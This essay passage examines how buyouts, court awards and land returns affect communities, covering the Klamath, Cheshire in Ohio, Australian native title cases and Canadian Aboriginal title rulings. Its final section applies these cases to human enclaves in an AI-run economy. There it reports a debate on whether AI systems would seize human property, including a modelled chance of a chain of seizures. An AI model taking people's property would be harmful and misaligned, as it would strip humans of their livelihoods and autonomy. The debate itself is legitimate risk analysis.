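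Termination did not cause all of these problems. Before the payments, Watters had found that few Klamath had jobs, that local businesses avoided hiring them, and that they died younger than their white neighbours. But he had reported these facts as evidence that the tribe wasn't ready for termination, so Congress had a warning that many people would need more than money.

Levine contrasts the Klamath with the tribes of the Warm Springs Reservation, about 150 miles to the north, who kept their land and by 1972 owned logging, livestock and resort businesses. The comparison is suggestive, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Many more outsiders had moved onto the Klamath reservation to work in logging, and a federal official told Levine that the Klamath's wealth had weakened the tribe before termination.

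The community did survive. Termination had not abolished the treaty right to hunt and fish. In *Kimball v. Callahan* (1974), a federal appeals court held that even members who had taken the cash kept this right on much of the land sold to pay them. In 1979 the court extended the right to everyone on the final roll and their descendants, including children born too late to join the tribe. Oregon could still regulate hunting and fishing for conservation. During the 1970s the Klamath re-established a tribal council and appointed a wildlife commission.

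Congress restored federal recognition in August 1986 but did not return the reservation. The Oregon Encyclopedia puts the tribes' remaining land at about 300 acres in a dozen small areas. The tribes have since gained considerable influence over how others manage the region's natural resources, as Bilka describes in a dissertation on their activism. So payments to individuals left the group without legal recognition for 25 years but did not permanently destroy it, and it recovered with the help of a right that nobody had converted into money.

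### The sale of Cheshire

Cheshire, a village on the Ohio River, had no treaty to protect it, so it is only a partial comparison. But it had a council and a territory, its residents were free to refuse, and the buyer paid far more than market value.

The Gavin power plant, one of the largest coal-burning plants in the United States, stood at the edge of the village. In the summer of 2001, two new pollution controls at the plant interacted to produce a bluish mist of sulphuric acid. Residents reported burning eyes and blistered lips. They hired lawyers, who negotiated with the plant's owner, American Electric Power.

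The idea of a sale came from the residents' side. According to the Los Angeles Times' *To Holdouts, Offer to Buy Ohio Town Is Dust in Wind*, somebody suggested, perhaps half in jest, that the company buy the whole village. The plant's manager thought this was crazy until he considered that the company needed riverfront land to unload coal. ABC News reported that residents had proposed the $20 million price.

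The company announced the deal in April 2002. *The strange deal that created a ghost town* (Leon, 2021) reports that 90 homeowners received about $150,000 each, roughly three times market value, and that the lawyers took $5.6 million. Sellers gave up the right to sue the company, even if they later became seriously ill. Older residents could take the money and live in their homes rent-free until they died.

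Three times market value may be less generous than it sounds. Jennifer Harrison, who sat on the village council and sold her own house, told Leon that property next to the plant had become worthless. The company was also buying protection from lawsuits. Harrison still thought the price was fair and was glad to accept it, though her husband cried when the company demolished their house.

Most of the 221 residents left. Boots Hern, aged 82, refused, and repainted her front door that August to show that she was staying. The Los Angeles Times put the number of holdouts that summer at half a dozen, while the Herald-Standard's *Power company offers cash for homes and promise not to sue* put it at a dozen or so. In 2005 The Ironton Tribune's *Cheshire is growing again after latest annexation* reported that 21 people still lived there.

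The company expected the village to dissolve, but a vote to disband it failed. The remaining residents then tried to expand the village's boundaries. In 2004 county commissioners rejected their petition after the company's lawyers challenged the number of signatures, as The Vindicator's *Attempt to revive ghost town fails* reported. A smaller annexation succeeded in 2005, adding 394 acres and about 120 residents. The company agreed not to oppose it if the council guaranteed the company's access to about 100 acres it owned in the enlarged village.

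Cheshire therefore still exists as a municipality, but most of its present residents did not live there before the buyout. The opposite happened to the Klamath, whose legal body disappeared while the people and their descendants still thought of themselves as a tribe. The new Cheshire is also fragile, with 132 residents and no police force by 2021. Under Ohio law, a court can dissolve a village of 150 people or fewer if it meets certain other conditions, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Village Dissolution*.

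### Why so few people held out

Almost everyone sold, although economists would expect a deal like this to have holdouts and residents who left the organising to others. The company could withdraw its offer if it could not get enough of the parcels it needed.

Parchomovsky and Siegelman (2004), in *Selling Mayberry*, combined ethnographic research in Cheshire with economic theory to explain this. They argue that the usual account leaves out community. Much of what residents valued about Cheshire was one another, so anyone who refused to sell while her neighbours left would keep her house but lose much of what made her want to stay. A close community may therefore have fewer holdouts than a group of strangers would.

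House prices had a similar effect. Scott Lucas, a former mayor, told the Los Angeles Times that residents would have been happy to stay, but that a house whose owner didn't sell to the plant probably "won't be worth a dime". Hern was attached mainly to the place where she had met, married and buried her husband, and that attachment didn't depend on her neighbours staying.

### A model with ten households

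Suppose a buyer offers each of ten identical households 300 for a home with a market value of 100, the same ratio as in Cheshire. Staying is worth 400 to a household if all its neighbours stay, but 30 less for each neighbour who leaves.

| Neighbours who have left | Value of staying | Best response to an offer of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | Stay |
| 1 | 370 | Stay |
| 2 | 340 | Stay |
| 3 | 310 | Stay |
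| 4 | 280 | Sell |
| 9 | 130 | Sell |

Nobody gains by selling first. But once four households have gone, staying is worth only 280, less than the buyer's price of 300, so the others sell too. All ten end up with 300 instead of 400, a combined loss of 1,000, even though each sale is voluntary and the buyer pays everyone in full.

The first four may leave because they expect everyone else to go. A household that expects to be the last one left values staying at only 130, so it would accept far less than 300. Before the Klamath vote, the government published an appraisal that assumed about 70% of the members would withdraw, which may have encouraged this kind of expectation.

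The first four may also value the place less than the others do. If staying is worth only 290 to them from the start, each gains 10 by selling. The other six then sell as well and lose 100 each. In total, the four gain 40 and the six lose 600 from the buyout.

A patient buyer could also negotiate with one household at a time. It would have to pay the first just over 400, the second just over 370, and so on down to just over 130 for the last. The total is about 2,650, although the households together valued the neighbourhood at 4,000. This assumes that early sellers do not foresee the collapse. If they do, they may accept less.

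The model leaves out a good deal. In Cheshire, the mist and the fear of falling house prices pushed people to leave, and some had wanted to go anyway. Among the Klamath, those who stayed eventually received more money than those who left. The model fits the loss of neighbours and self-government better than the value of timber. It still shows that individual consent is weak evidence that a community is no worse off, because each person can refuse an offer but cannot make others do the same.

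### The right to leave with a share

Some members may have good reasons to leave, such as living hundreds of miles away, disliking the council or needing the money. Crawford said he had fought for the individual rights of Indians for thirty years. Wesley D'Ewart, an assistant secretary of the Interior, argued that the government could not deny an Indian "his freedom of choice in the use of what is his personal property". A community that could keep everyone's wealth for ever would have little reason to treat dissenters well.

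This is a strong argument for letting people leave, but a weaker one for letting each leaver take an equal share of the capital. Someone who moves out of a town can sell her house, but she does not receive a share of the town's parks. Tribal timber is a harder case, since the Klamath received regular payments from it, much as shareholders receive dividends. But a tribe's children become members at birth, whereas shareholders' children are not normally born owning shares. D'Ewart's argument treats the people alive in 1954 as the only owners. Dividing the capital among them left nothing for the five children of Levine's interviewee who were born too late.

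The Klamath council's own bill was a sensible compromise, because it let members leave with cash while the tribe kept the land. It would have worked only if few people left at a time. Members' timber payments totalled about $1.7 million a year, enough to buy out about 40 people annually at $43,000 each. Paying 1,659 people would have taken more than 40 years, and those who stayed would have received nothing from the timber in the meantime. A community could instead pay departing members in instalments or limit how many are bought out each year. Either would burden people who wanted to leave immediately, but neither would force the others to sell their land.

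### Votes, inalienable land and common funds

The ten households would avoid their loss if they voted together and agreed that nobody would sell unless the group accepted. They would refuse 300 and could hold out for more than 400. Reason's *All or Nothing at All* (1989) describes homeowners who sold their whole neighbourhood as a single tract. Their lawyer estimated that each received about five times what their home would have sold for separately.

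Heller and Hills (2008), in *Land Assembly Districts*, propose giving neighbourhoods a condominium-like legal structure for such decisions, so that residents could veto a project or share in its profits. Nelson and Norcross, in *Moving Past Kelo*, propose private associations that could sell only if a large supermajority agreed.

The size of the required majority matters when households value staying differently. Suppose six households value staying at 250 and four at 600, and a buyer offers 300. Under simple majority rule, the sale would go through. The six would gain 300 in total and the four would lose 1,200. A rule requiring eight votes out of ten would block the sale, but it would also let three households stop a sale that the other seven badly needed.

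The question put to members also matters. Nearly 78% of the Klamath withdrew, more than the three-fourths that the Sioux treaty required for a sale. But they were choosing what to do with their own shares after Congress had already decided to end federal supervision. The General Council had rejected dividing all the property by 95 votes to 4. Only 99 people voted, and members who lived far away may have felt differently. Still, a person can consistently vote against breaking up a community and then take the cash once the break-up seems certain.

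Making the land inalienable prevents the first sale and therefore the rush that follows. The rule also prevents a sale that nearly everyone wants, and it lasts only as long as the stronger power keeps it. Klamath land was protected from sale before 1954, when Congress passed a law removing the protection.

Holding money in common can protect a group that has already lost its land. The Wisconsin Oneida and the tribes of Fort Berthold kept funds that paid for shared projects, whereas Congress divided the Western Shoshone fund among individuals. But common ownership did not protect the Klamath who remained. A bank managed their property, and they could not use the periodic vote to replace the bank without also putting the land at risk. At Fort Berthold, the members cannot vote to divide the capital. A member who moves away cannot take a share of it with her. This disadvantages her, but her departure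 does not force the tribe to sell anything.

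## Awards for cultural loss, and the return of land

Market value leaves out much of what land means to a community. Australian courts now award a separate sum for damage to a people's spiritual connection with its land. Elsewhere, courts and governments have sometimes tried to return the land or provide other land in its place, and to pay money only for what they cannot return.

### The Timber Creek method

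In Australia, native title means the rights in land that Indigenous people hold under their own traditional laws and customs. The Native Title Act of 1993 entitles them to compensation "on just terms" when a government ends or impairs those rights. Courts had not settled how to calculate that compensation until the High Court of Australia (2019) decided a case from Timber Creek, a small town in the Northern Territory.

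Between 1980 and 1996 the Northern Territory government granted land and built public works in the town of Timber Creek. The University of Melbourne's *Northern Territory v Griffiths (Deceased) and Jones* counts 53 such acts that impaired or ended the native title of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples. Brennan (2019), in *Timber Creek and Australia's Second Chance to Grasp the Opportunity of Mabo*, recalls that they first went to court to defend their land against compulsory acquisition, not to seek money, 20 years before the High Court ruled. Many of them had died by the time of the ruling.

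The High Court divided the loss into two parts. The first, economic loss, is what a willing buyer would have paid for the rights. The court based it on freehold value, the market price of outright ownership. The claimants' rights were non-exclusive, meaning they could use the land but not keep other people out, so the court allowed them 50% of freehold value, with simple interest.

Cultural loss is the harm to the group's connection with its country. A judge hears evidence from members and anthropologists about that connection and what the government's acts did to it, then chooses a sum that the Australian community would now regard as fair. The High Court called this a "social judgment" and, like the first appeal court, upheld an award of A$1.3 million for an area of only 1.27 square kilometres. The total award still fell, according to the Northern Land Council's *NLC welcomes High Court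 judgment of native title compensation at Timber Creek*, from A$3.3 million at trial to A$2.9 million on the first appeal, and the High Court reduced it again.

This method improves on market value because it requires a judge to consider how each loss affects the claimants' country as a whole. The High Court compared that country to a painting with holes punched in it. An appraiser who prices parcels separately would miss the effect on the whole.

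It also partly answers whether a community should be compared with its own members or with the people around it, which Lee's fairness argument left open. Members of the community provide the evidence of their loss, but the wider society's sense of fairness determines the amount of the award. Nobody asks the holders what they would have accepted. This may spare people who find it offensive to put a price on sacred land, but the award can be far below any price they would have agreed to.

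### McArthur River

The next award came seven years later and concerned the McArthur River mine and its port, also in the Northern Territory. The mine and port affected about 130 square kilometres of land in which the Gudanji, Yanyuwa and Yanyuwa-Marra peoples held non-exclusive rights. The National Native Title Tribunal's *Compensation Decision Gudanji Yanyuwa and Yanyuwa Marra Peoples v Northern Territory* (2026) describes the case as only the second since Timber Creek in which a court had set an amount for native title compensation.

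Justice Banks-Smith of the Federal Court calculated that the Timber Creek rate would produce about A$134 million for the larger area. She treated this only as a rough check. The mine had not heavily disturbed all of the leased land, and the claimants' rights had survived in part. She assessed the cultural loss at A$60 million and deducted A$6 million because the claimants had made an agreement with the mine's owner, leaving A$54 million.

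### The Yindjibarndi and Fortescue

The Yindjibarndi are a people of about 1,000 whose country lies in the Pilbara, an iron-mining region of Western Australia. They applied for recognition of their native title in July 2003. While they waited, the state granted mining leases and licences over some of the land they had claimed to companies in the Fortescue group. Fortescue opened the Solomon Hub, a complex of iron ore mines, in 2012. In 2017 the Federal Court recognised the Yindjibarndi's title, including an exclusive right to parts of the land. By then Fortescue had been mining for five years without their agreement.

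The corporation that represents the Yindjibarndi people sued for more than A$1.8 billion. In *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)*, Justice Burley (2026) awarded A$150 million for cultural loss. The award for economic loss was A$136,757, plus A$217,152 in interest.

| | Yindjibarndi's claim | Western Australia's figure | Fortescue's figure | Award, before interest |
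|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | Over A$800 million | A$128,114 | At most A$95,197 | A$136,757 |
| Cultural loss | A$1 billion | A$5–10 million | At most A$8 million | A$150 million |

The Yindjibarndi based their economic claim on what miners in the Pilbara usually pay for consent. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of the judgment (2026), they put this at roughly 0.5% of the value of the ore, and calculated what Fortescue would owe by the time the mines were due to close in 2045. Burley decided that the Native Title Act did not allow this approach, and that in any case the experts had not proved the figures. He valued the land at the freehold price of country suited mainly to grazing. He started from the full price where the Yindjibarndi had exclusive rights and from half of it elsewhere, then made deductions because their rights would revive when the leases ended.

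The result is about A$2.40 a hectare for the whole claim area. Burley allowed compound interest because he accepted that the corporation would have invested the money, but compounding makes little difference when the original sum is so small. The Sioux and the Timber Creek claimants received only simple interest.

The Yindjibarndi's title does not include minerals, so an award based on ore would have paid them for something they did not own. That is a reasonable argument for the judge's approach. But a farmer who owns no minerals can still charge a mining company for access if he is free to refuse, and the price will depend on what the company expects to earn. The Yindjibarndi argued that they had lost the chance to make that kind of bargain. Burley held that their statutory right to negotiate was not itself a native title right, and that losing it was not a separate economic loss. Fennell's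 complaint that market value leaves out the share of a project's profit an owner could have bargained for therefore applies to this award too.

### How the judge reached A$150 million

Burley heard some of the evidence on Yindjibarndi country and saw the mines in operation. Fortescue had fenced off about 135 square kilometres, and people needed its permission to enter. Its own documents listed 240 heritage places from which it had removed artefacts. The mine had completely destroyed 124 of them. Government agencies had approved all of this without the Yindjibarndi's approval.

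Judith Coppin, a Yindjibarndi woman, told the court that she saw the mine's lights from a road at night and asked her husband what they were. He told her it was her country being blown up. Other witnesses compared the loss to the death of a child. They believe their ancestors' spirits lived in the caves and hills that the mine removed, and that those spirits are now homeless.

The award was higher because the land had been almost untouched before 2012, some of the rights were exclusive, and the Yindjibarndi regard their country as a single whole in which damage to one part weakens the rest. Burley also found that they could no longer take children to the mined area to teach them about it.

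Other factors lowered the award. Most of the 563 square kilometres in the claim lay outside the mines and had been harmed much less. The Yindjibarndi still had other country where they could hold ceremonies. Fortescue argued that their rights would return when mining ended, but Burley gave this argument little weight for the mines, because people might be unable to enter them until about 2100 and he thought some of the harm was permanent.

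He also compared the earlier awards. At the Timber Creek rate, the whole claim area would have been worth about A$576 million, which he rejected as excessive. The same rate applied to the mines alone gives about A$139 million, close to the sum he chose, though he did not say he had derived his sum that way.

| | Timber Creek | McArthur River | Yindjibarndi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the claim | 1.27 km² | 130.7 km² | 563 km² |
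| Rights affected | Non-exclusive | Non-exclusive | Exclusive over about two-fifths |
| Cultural loss | A$1.3 million | A$60 million before the deduction | A$150 million |
| Per square kilometre | About A$1,020,000 | About A$460,000 | About A$270,000 |

The rate fell with each larger claim. This may be sensible, because grief does not grow in proportion to area, and large claims include land with little damage. It also shows how much discretion a judge has. Western Australia and the Yindjibarndi relied on the same High Court decision, yet one side's figure was at least 100 times the other's. Neither a community nor a company planning a mine can know in advance how a court will value the community's connection to the land.

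### Reactions and appeals

The court made its final orders on 1 July 2026, totalling about A$150.3 million. Torre (2026), in *Federal Court issues orders in landmark native title compensation case*, reports that Michael Woodley, the chief executive of the Yindjibarndi corporation, had expressed some disappointment with the ruling. "They dig our ground up for nothing, give us nothing in return," Coppin told reporters, according to SBS.

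The Yindjibarndi voted unanimously to appeal. In *Australian Indigenous group appeals compensation ruling over Fortescue's mining impact*, Burton (2026) reports their argument that the court should have based the economic award on the usual royalties in the Pilbara and compensated them for divisions the mine caused in their community. Fortescue has said that it tried for 15 years to reach a settlement and that it has paid the award.

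Western Australia's attorney-general, Tony Buti, supported compensation for the Yindjibarndi but also appealed. He told reporters that the law needed to be clear for future negotiations, according to Xinhua's *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue* (2026). Fortescue appealed in September. All the main parties have now appealed to the Full Court of the Federal Court, so the A$150 million award could rise or fall (McNamara, *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court's native title compensation ruling*, 2026).

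### What a large award does for autonomy

The award gives the Yindjibarndi substantial funds. If their corporation invested A$150 million and earned 3% a year after inflation, it could spend A$4.5 million each year without reducing the capital. That is about A$4,500 for each member, or enough to run schools, clinics or businesses for the whole group. The Fort Berthold tribes used their second payment in much the same way.

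The award does not give the Yindjibarndi a veto over mining. Under the Native Title Act, people have a right to negotiate when a miner wants their land, but a tribunal can let the project go ahead if the talks fail. Fortescue may continue mining now that it has paid. The Yindjibarndi have not regained territorial rule either, since they still need the company's permission to enter the mined area.

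Under Yindjibarndi law, outsiders must ask before they enter, and taking control of another people's country is theft. Burley held that he could not separately compensate Fortescue's entry without permission. But he did count the spiritual harm of being unable to protect the land, and he described the people's sense of powerlessness as "a potent component of loss". The award therefore covers the distress of losing control but not the loss of control itself, so a community that bore the same loss more calmly would presumably receive less.

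Burley also refused to compensate for the split in the community. Some members, known as the Wirlu-Murra group, had disagreed with the corporation about whether to make a deal with Fortescue. He found no proof that Fortescue's conduct had caused the division, and he held that negotiations were not part of the government acts for which the law provides compensation. If the appeal fails on this point, a group will be able to get compensation under Australian law for lost connection to its land, but not for a division among its members over whether to sell access to that land, though the division may damage the group's continuity as much.

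Large awards could still strengthen communities in future negotiations. A company that expected to pay A$8 million for cultural loss and now risks A$150 million has more reason to seek agreement before it starts digging. It may also prefer an agreement because it avoids years of litigation and bad publicity. But the Yindjibarndi valued the usual royalties at more than A$800 million, an estimate the judge did not accept. On that estimate, Fortescue has paid less than a fifth of what consent would have cost. If the estimate is even roughly right, a wealthy miner can save money by going ahead without consent.

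### Article 28 and the return of land

Article 28 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, provides for redress when others have taken, used or damaged a people's land without their free, prior and informed consent. Redress can include returning the land or, when that is not possible, fair compensation. Unless the people agree otherwise, compensation should take the form of "lands, territories and resources equal in quality, size and legal status", or of money or other appropriate redress.

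The Tuscarora and the Oneida both bought land that had weaker legal protection than reservation land held by the United States. The words "legal status" in Article 28 address this problem, because a government that followed the article would have to provide land with the same legal protection as the land it took.

Article 28 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples offers limited protection because it allows money as an alternative to replacement land and does not define when restitution is impossible. The Declaration is also not a treaty, so it does not bind states by itself. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand voted against it, though they later endorsed it.

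### Sawhoyamaxa and the ranch in Paraguay

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had already ordered the return of land in *Sawhoyamaxa Indigenous Community v. Paraguay* (2006). The Sawhoyamaxa, an Enxet community, had lost their land to private ranches in the Chaco, a dry plain in western Paraguay. Many of them lived in shacks beside a highway without clean water or medical care. The court held Paraguay responsible for the deaths of several members, most of them children, from preventable illnesses.

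Paraguay argued that the ranch's owners held registered title and used the land productively, and that a treaty with Germany protected their investment. The court replied that the treaty allowed expropriation for a public purpose, and that returning land to an Indigenous community could be such a purpose. It held that people who lose traditional land against their will keep a claim to it while their relationship with the land lasts. If innocent buyers now own it, the community is entitled either to its return or to other land of equal size and quality.

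This decision reverses the usual roles in a taking, because the state would use eminent domain to take a landowner's land for a protected community and would pay the landowner. For a ranch run as an investment, the compensation argument works fairly well, because the owners can buy another ranch and don't lose a government, a language or a place of worship. The arguments of Goodin and Radin, which count against paying the Sawhoyamaxa for their homeland, support paying the ranchers for their land if they value it only for income.

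The international court gave Paraguay three years to hand over the community's land and ordered it to set up a US$1 million development fund. Paraguay missed the deadline, and the court could not make it act on time. In 2013, after living by the road for more than two decades, families moved back onto part of the ranch without permission. Paraguay's congress passed a law in 2014 to expropriate about 14,400 hectares for them.

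### How Taos Pueblo recovered Blue Lake

Blue Lake lies in the mountains above Taos Pueblo, a town in New Mexico whose people have worshipped at the lake for centuries. In 1906 the United States made the lake and the surrounding forest part of a national forest without paying the Pueblo. In the 1920s the Pueblo offered to give up nearly $300,000 in compensation for other land in and around the town of Taos if the government returned the lake, but it received neither the money nor the lake.

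The Pueblo later brought a claim before the Indian Claims Commission, which found in 1965 that the government had taken the land without compensation. The Commission could only award money, so the Pueblo asked Congress for the lake itself. Pueblo leaders argued that outsiders' camping and logging interfered with their religion, and that no payment could put this right. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico opposed them, partly because he thought other tribes would make similar demands.

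In December 1970 President Nixon signed a bill returning 48,000 acres to the Pueblo. The United States holds the land in trust for the Pueblo, which must keep it as wilderness and use it for traditional purposes such as worship, hunting and gathering wood. This takes away some of the Pueblo's freedom, since it could not build a ski resort there even if its members wanted one. But the restriction fits the reason the Pueblo wanted the land, and its members can now decide who visits the lake.

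Returning the forest was easy in one respect, because the federal government already owned it and no one had to leave home. The Sioux are also asking only for federal land in the Black Hills, but they want far more of it, in an area with a large tourist trade and thousands of mining claims. Blue Lake shows that a tribe can refuse money and recover its land, but the Pueblo had to wait 64 years and needed Congress to agree.

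### The Maine settlement

The Passamaquoddy and the Penobscot had a stronger bargaining position. In the 1970s they claimed about 12.5 million acres, nearly two-thirds of Maine, because the state and its predecessor, Massachusetts, had acquired the land without the federal approval required by a 1790 law. The modern version of that law, section 177, also prevents the Bad River Band from selling its land without approval. After a federal appeals court held in 1975 that the law protected the Passamaquoddy, landowners and towns had reason to fear for their titles, and the state had reason to negotiate.

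Under the Maine Indian Claims Settlement Act of 1980, the tribes gave up their claims and the federal government provided $81.5 million, with $27 million for trust funds and $54.5 million to buy land, enough for about 300,000 acres. Members of both tribes had voted to accept the terms. The tribes bought from willing sellers, so nobody had to leave. A smaller group, the Houlton Band of Maliseet, received part of the land money.

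This settlement was much better than a typical award from the Indian Claims Commission. The tribes consented to it, kept ownership of the money, and replaced some of the land. The new land was only about 2.4% of the area in the original claim, but the tribes might have won nothing at trial.

The tribes in Maine gave up some jurisdiction as part of the settlement. It made most state laws apply on tribal land and gave the tribes roughly the powers of a Maine town, with an exception for "internal tribal matters". Later federal laws that benefit tribes do not apply in Maine if they would interfere with the state's authority, unless Congress says that they do. The tribes in Maine have therefore had to ask for powers that tribes elsewhere gain automatically under such laws.

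A community can gain land while losing some of its power to govern. The 1980 settlement gave the Maine tribes more resources and helped them continue as groups, but it reduced their authority over their territory. Judging it only by acreage or money would miss this loss. The settlement may still have been a reasonable bargain, because the tribes accepted it and Maine had long treated them as if they had almost no sovereignty.

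### The Cowichan ruling

Returning land is harder when private owners hold it. Canadian courts now disagree about what an Indigenous nation can win in that case.

Aboriginal title has a stronger legal basis in Canada than in the United States. Section 35 of Canada's constitution has protected it since 1982, and it does not depend on recognition by a treaty or statute. A nation that proves title has the right to exclusive use of the land and to decide what happens there. A government may override this right only if it can justify doing so to a court, so the nation has a partial veto.

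The Cowichan Tribes live mainly on Vancouver Island, but their ancestors had a summer village on the Fraser River, in what is now the city of Richmond, near Vancouver. Colonial officials sold the land to settlers in the nineteenth century. In August 2025, after a 513-day trial, Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court ruled that the Cowichan hold Aboriginal title to part of the area. The land belongs to the federal government, the city and private owners. Young found that the Crown (the government) had "unjustifiably" infringed Cowichan title when it granted private titles there (Powless, 2026, *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*).

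Young declared most of the federal and city titles invalid, but suspended that order for 18 months to allow an orderly transition. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel any private titles, and she did not. Instead, she declared that British Columbia must negotiate with them in good faith about reconciling private ownership with Aboriginal title. The ruling therefore gave the Cowichan a strong bargaining position over the private land but not possession of it.

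### The Wolastoqey ruling

Six Wolastoqey nations claim title to more than half of New Brunswick. Unlike the Cowichan, they sued private companies as well as governments, including the forestry company J.D. Irving. They asked for a declaration of title that covered the companies' land. In 2024 a trial judge removed the companies from the suit but left their land in it. She suggested that a court might direct the government to expropriate such land and return it to the nations.

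The companies appealed. In *J.D. Irving, Limited v. Wolastoqey Nations* (December 2025), the New Brunswick Court of Appeal struck out the request for a declaration of title over the companies' land. Justice Drapeau reasoned that Aboriginal title and private ownership both include exclusive possession, so a declaration would give the same land to two parties. He thought this would be "the death knell" of reconciliation between Indigenous people and other Canadians.

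The court allowed the Wolastoqey to seek a finding at trial that they have title to the companies' land, as a basis for compensation from the government, but they can no longer obtain a declaration enforceable against the owners. Some commentators have overstated the ruling as a complete rejection of Aboriginal claims to private land. The ruling did not affect the Wolastoqey's claims to government land.

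For privately held land, the New Brunswick court thus turned a property rule into a liability rule, much as American courts did with the Sioux treaty. If the Wolastoqey succeed at trial, a court will find that the government granted away their land, and the remedy will be money. The judges did not have to decide how to calculate the compensation. Market value would leave out the same losses as in other cases, and Canadian courts have no settled equivalent of Australia's award for cultural loss.

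The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case in 2026. It does not give reasons for such refusals, so its decision does not mean that it agreed with the New Brunswick court. The reasoning in the two rulings conflicts, because Young held that Aboriginal title can exist on privately owned land and the New Brunswick court would not let a judge declare it there. Differences between the cases make the conflict less direct. Young ruled after a full trial in which no private owner was a defendant and nobody asked her to remove one. The New Brunswick judges ruled before any trial, in a case against companies whose land the plaintiffs wanted. Neither province's courts have to follow the other's.

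### What current owners stand to lose

Montrose Properties, the largest private landowner in the Cowichan title area, has about 120 hectares of industrial land there, with distribution centres for companies such as Canadian Tire and Coca-Cola. After the ruling, it asked Young to reopen the trial, arguing that a declaration of Aboriginal title directly affected its property and that it should have had a chance to take part.

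Montrose's complaint is serious because it had bought land under a system of registered title that the province runs, and it had done nothing wrong. An earlier judge in the case had decided that the Cowichan did not have to formally notify private owners. Western Shoshone from outside the Temoak Band made much the same objection when they lost their title in a case that others had brought. If they deserved a hearing, so did Montrose, unless it knew about the case and chose to stay out.

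Young rejected the request in June 2026 and called it an "abuse of process". Gupta (2026) reports in *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long* that a First Nation chief made a similar point. Montrose has appealed, according to Daily Hive's *Richmond developer appeals judge's refusal to reopen Cowichan Aboriginal title case*.

Owners also face losses before anyone takes their land. Lenders and buyers may hesitate while two titles overlap, and nobody compensates an owner for a sale that falls through. Nozick's argument about fear applies here too. In *'An eternity of agony'*, Forster (2026) describes a new coalition that asked candidates in October 2026, before British Columbia's election, to promise stronger protection for private property, even at the expense of Indigenous rights.

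Waldron's argument about innocent people who have built their lives in a place applies strongly to a family in its home, but less strongly to a company that rents out warehouses, which could accept market value and buy others. If a government wanted to return some private land, it could start with industrial sites and vacant land whose owners were willing to sell, and leave homes alone. The province could also promise to cover owners' losses while it negotiates, since the Crown granted the same land twice.

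### The appeals and British Columbia's change of government

The federal government, British Columbia and Richmond have appealed the Cowichan ruling, and the appeals appear to be undecided as of December 2026. The Cowichan have also appealed, because Young recognised their title to only part of the area they claimed. A higher court could reduce the title area, enlarge it, or adopt New Brunswick's view of private land.

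The Supreme Court of Canada may give some guidance in another case first. *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported in October that the court will consider the Nuchatlaht First Nation's claim to about 200 square kilometres of Nootka Island, off Vancouver Island.

British Columbia's new Conservative government plans to repeal the provincial law that commits it to the UN Declaration, including Article 28. The NDP, then in government, also spoke against the law during the election campaign (Waters, 2026, *B.C.'s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue*). The Supreme Court of Canada had agreed to hear a case about the law's legal force, brought by the Gitxaała Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation over mining claims. On 2 December the province's attorney general, Caroline Elliott, asked the court to wait until after the spring 2027 legislative session,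 because repeal would make most of the case pointless (Joveski, 2026, *B.C. seeks pause in Supreme Court case*).

Repeal would remove a promise that many First Nations without a court judgment have relied on in negotiations, and the province would not owe them compensation for withdrawing it. Repeal would not cancel the Cowichan's title, because that title rests on the constitution, which a province cannot change on its own.

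## Guaranteed compensation for human enclaves in an economy run by AI systems

Nobody has yet set up a human enclave, a self-governing territory for people within an AI-run economy, so claims about how one would fare rest on argument and on comparison with communities that have held land under a stronger power. The premise that the community can enforce payment looks harder to satisfy for an enclave than it was for the tribes. British Columbia's government can repeal its promise to First Nations, but it still answers to voters, some of whom belong to First Nations. An enclave might depend on a government or on AI owners that don't need its residents' votes or work.

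### Why AI systems might respect human property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that people would be safer if AI systems could own property too. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He would let any AI with lasting goals earn wages, make contracts and hold land or shares. Even if people did no useful work and lived on rent and dividends, he argues, AI systems would leave them their property, because each would fear that its own could be taken next.

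Assadi's example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. He thinks they hold back mainly because seizing everything Alaskans own would make every other owner fear the same, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. He cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories and industrial output fell by about 80%, although there was also a civil war.

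In the 2026 podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan suggested that AI systems could distinguish owners who do useful work from owners who do none, and so take people's property without making any working AI feel threatened. Assadi answered that every working AI will one day be obsolete. When better models replace it, it will live on its savings, just as people would, and will regret having helped set a precedent for robbing idle owners. His argument requires AI progress to continue long after people have stopped being useful, which both men thought plausible.

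Filan also pointed out that people don't spare pigs in the hope that AI systems will one day spare people. Assadi replied that animals cannot understand a trade. He added that most people have never thought about setting an example for something stronger than themselves, whereas AI systems will know from the start that better ones are coming. (Perhaps, he said, he should go back to being a vegetarian.)

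Filan's worry about chain reactions is harder to answer. Suppose 100 AI systems each have an independent 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and the first seizure makes others more likely. The chance that at least one system starts a chain reaction is about 39%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AI systems might police one another to protect the arrangement they all rely on.

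Assadi's argument also assumes that there are many AI systems and that none is self-sufficient. A self-sufficient system would face no threat from others and have no economy to protect. He gives a 5% to 10% chance to the kind of runaway software improvement that might produce such a system.

### Jefferson's plan for a smaller enclave

The dispossession of American Indians looks like a counterexample, and Assadi responds by distinguishing two policies. Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to give up hunting for modern farming, which by Assadi's rough estimate would have let them live on a tenth of their land. The United States would have obtained the rest through what Assadi, talking to Filan, called "a semi-coerced sale". It would have paid in ploughs or training, then recognised the tribe's borders around the remaining land. Andrew Jackson abandoned this approach, broke the government's treaties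 with the Cherokee and other tribes, and sent them to Oklahoma.

Assadi thinks Jackson's policy was irrational even for the United States, because it gave tribes farther west good reason to fight rather than negotiate. He calls Jefferson's plan economically rational but does not claim it was just.

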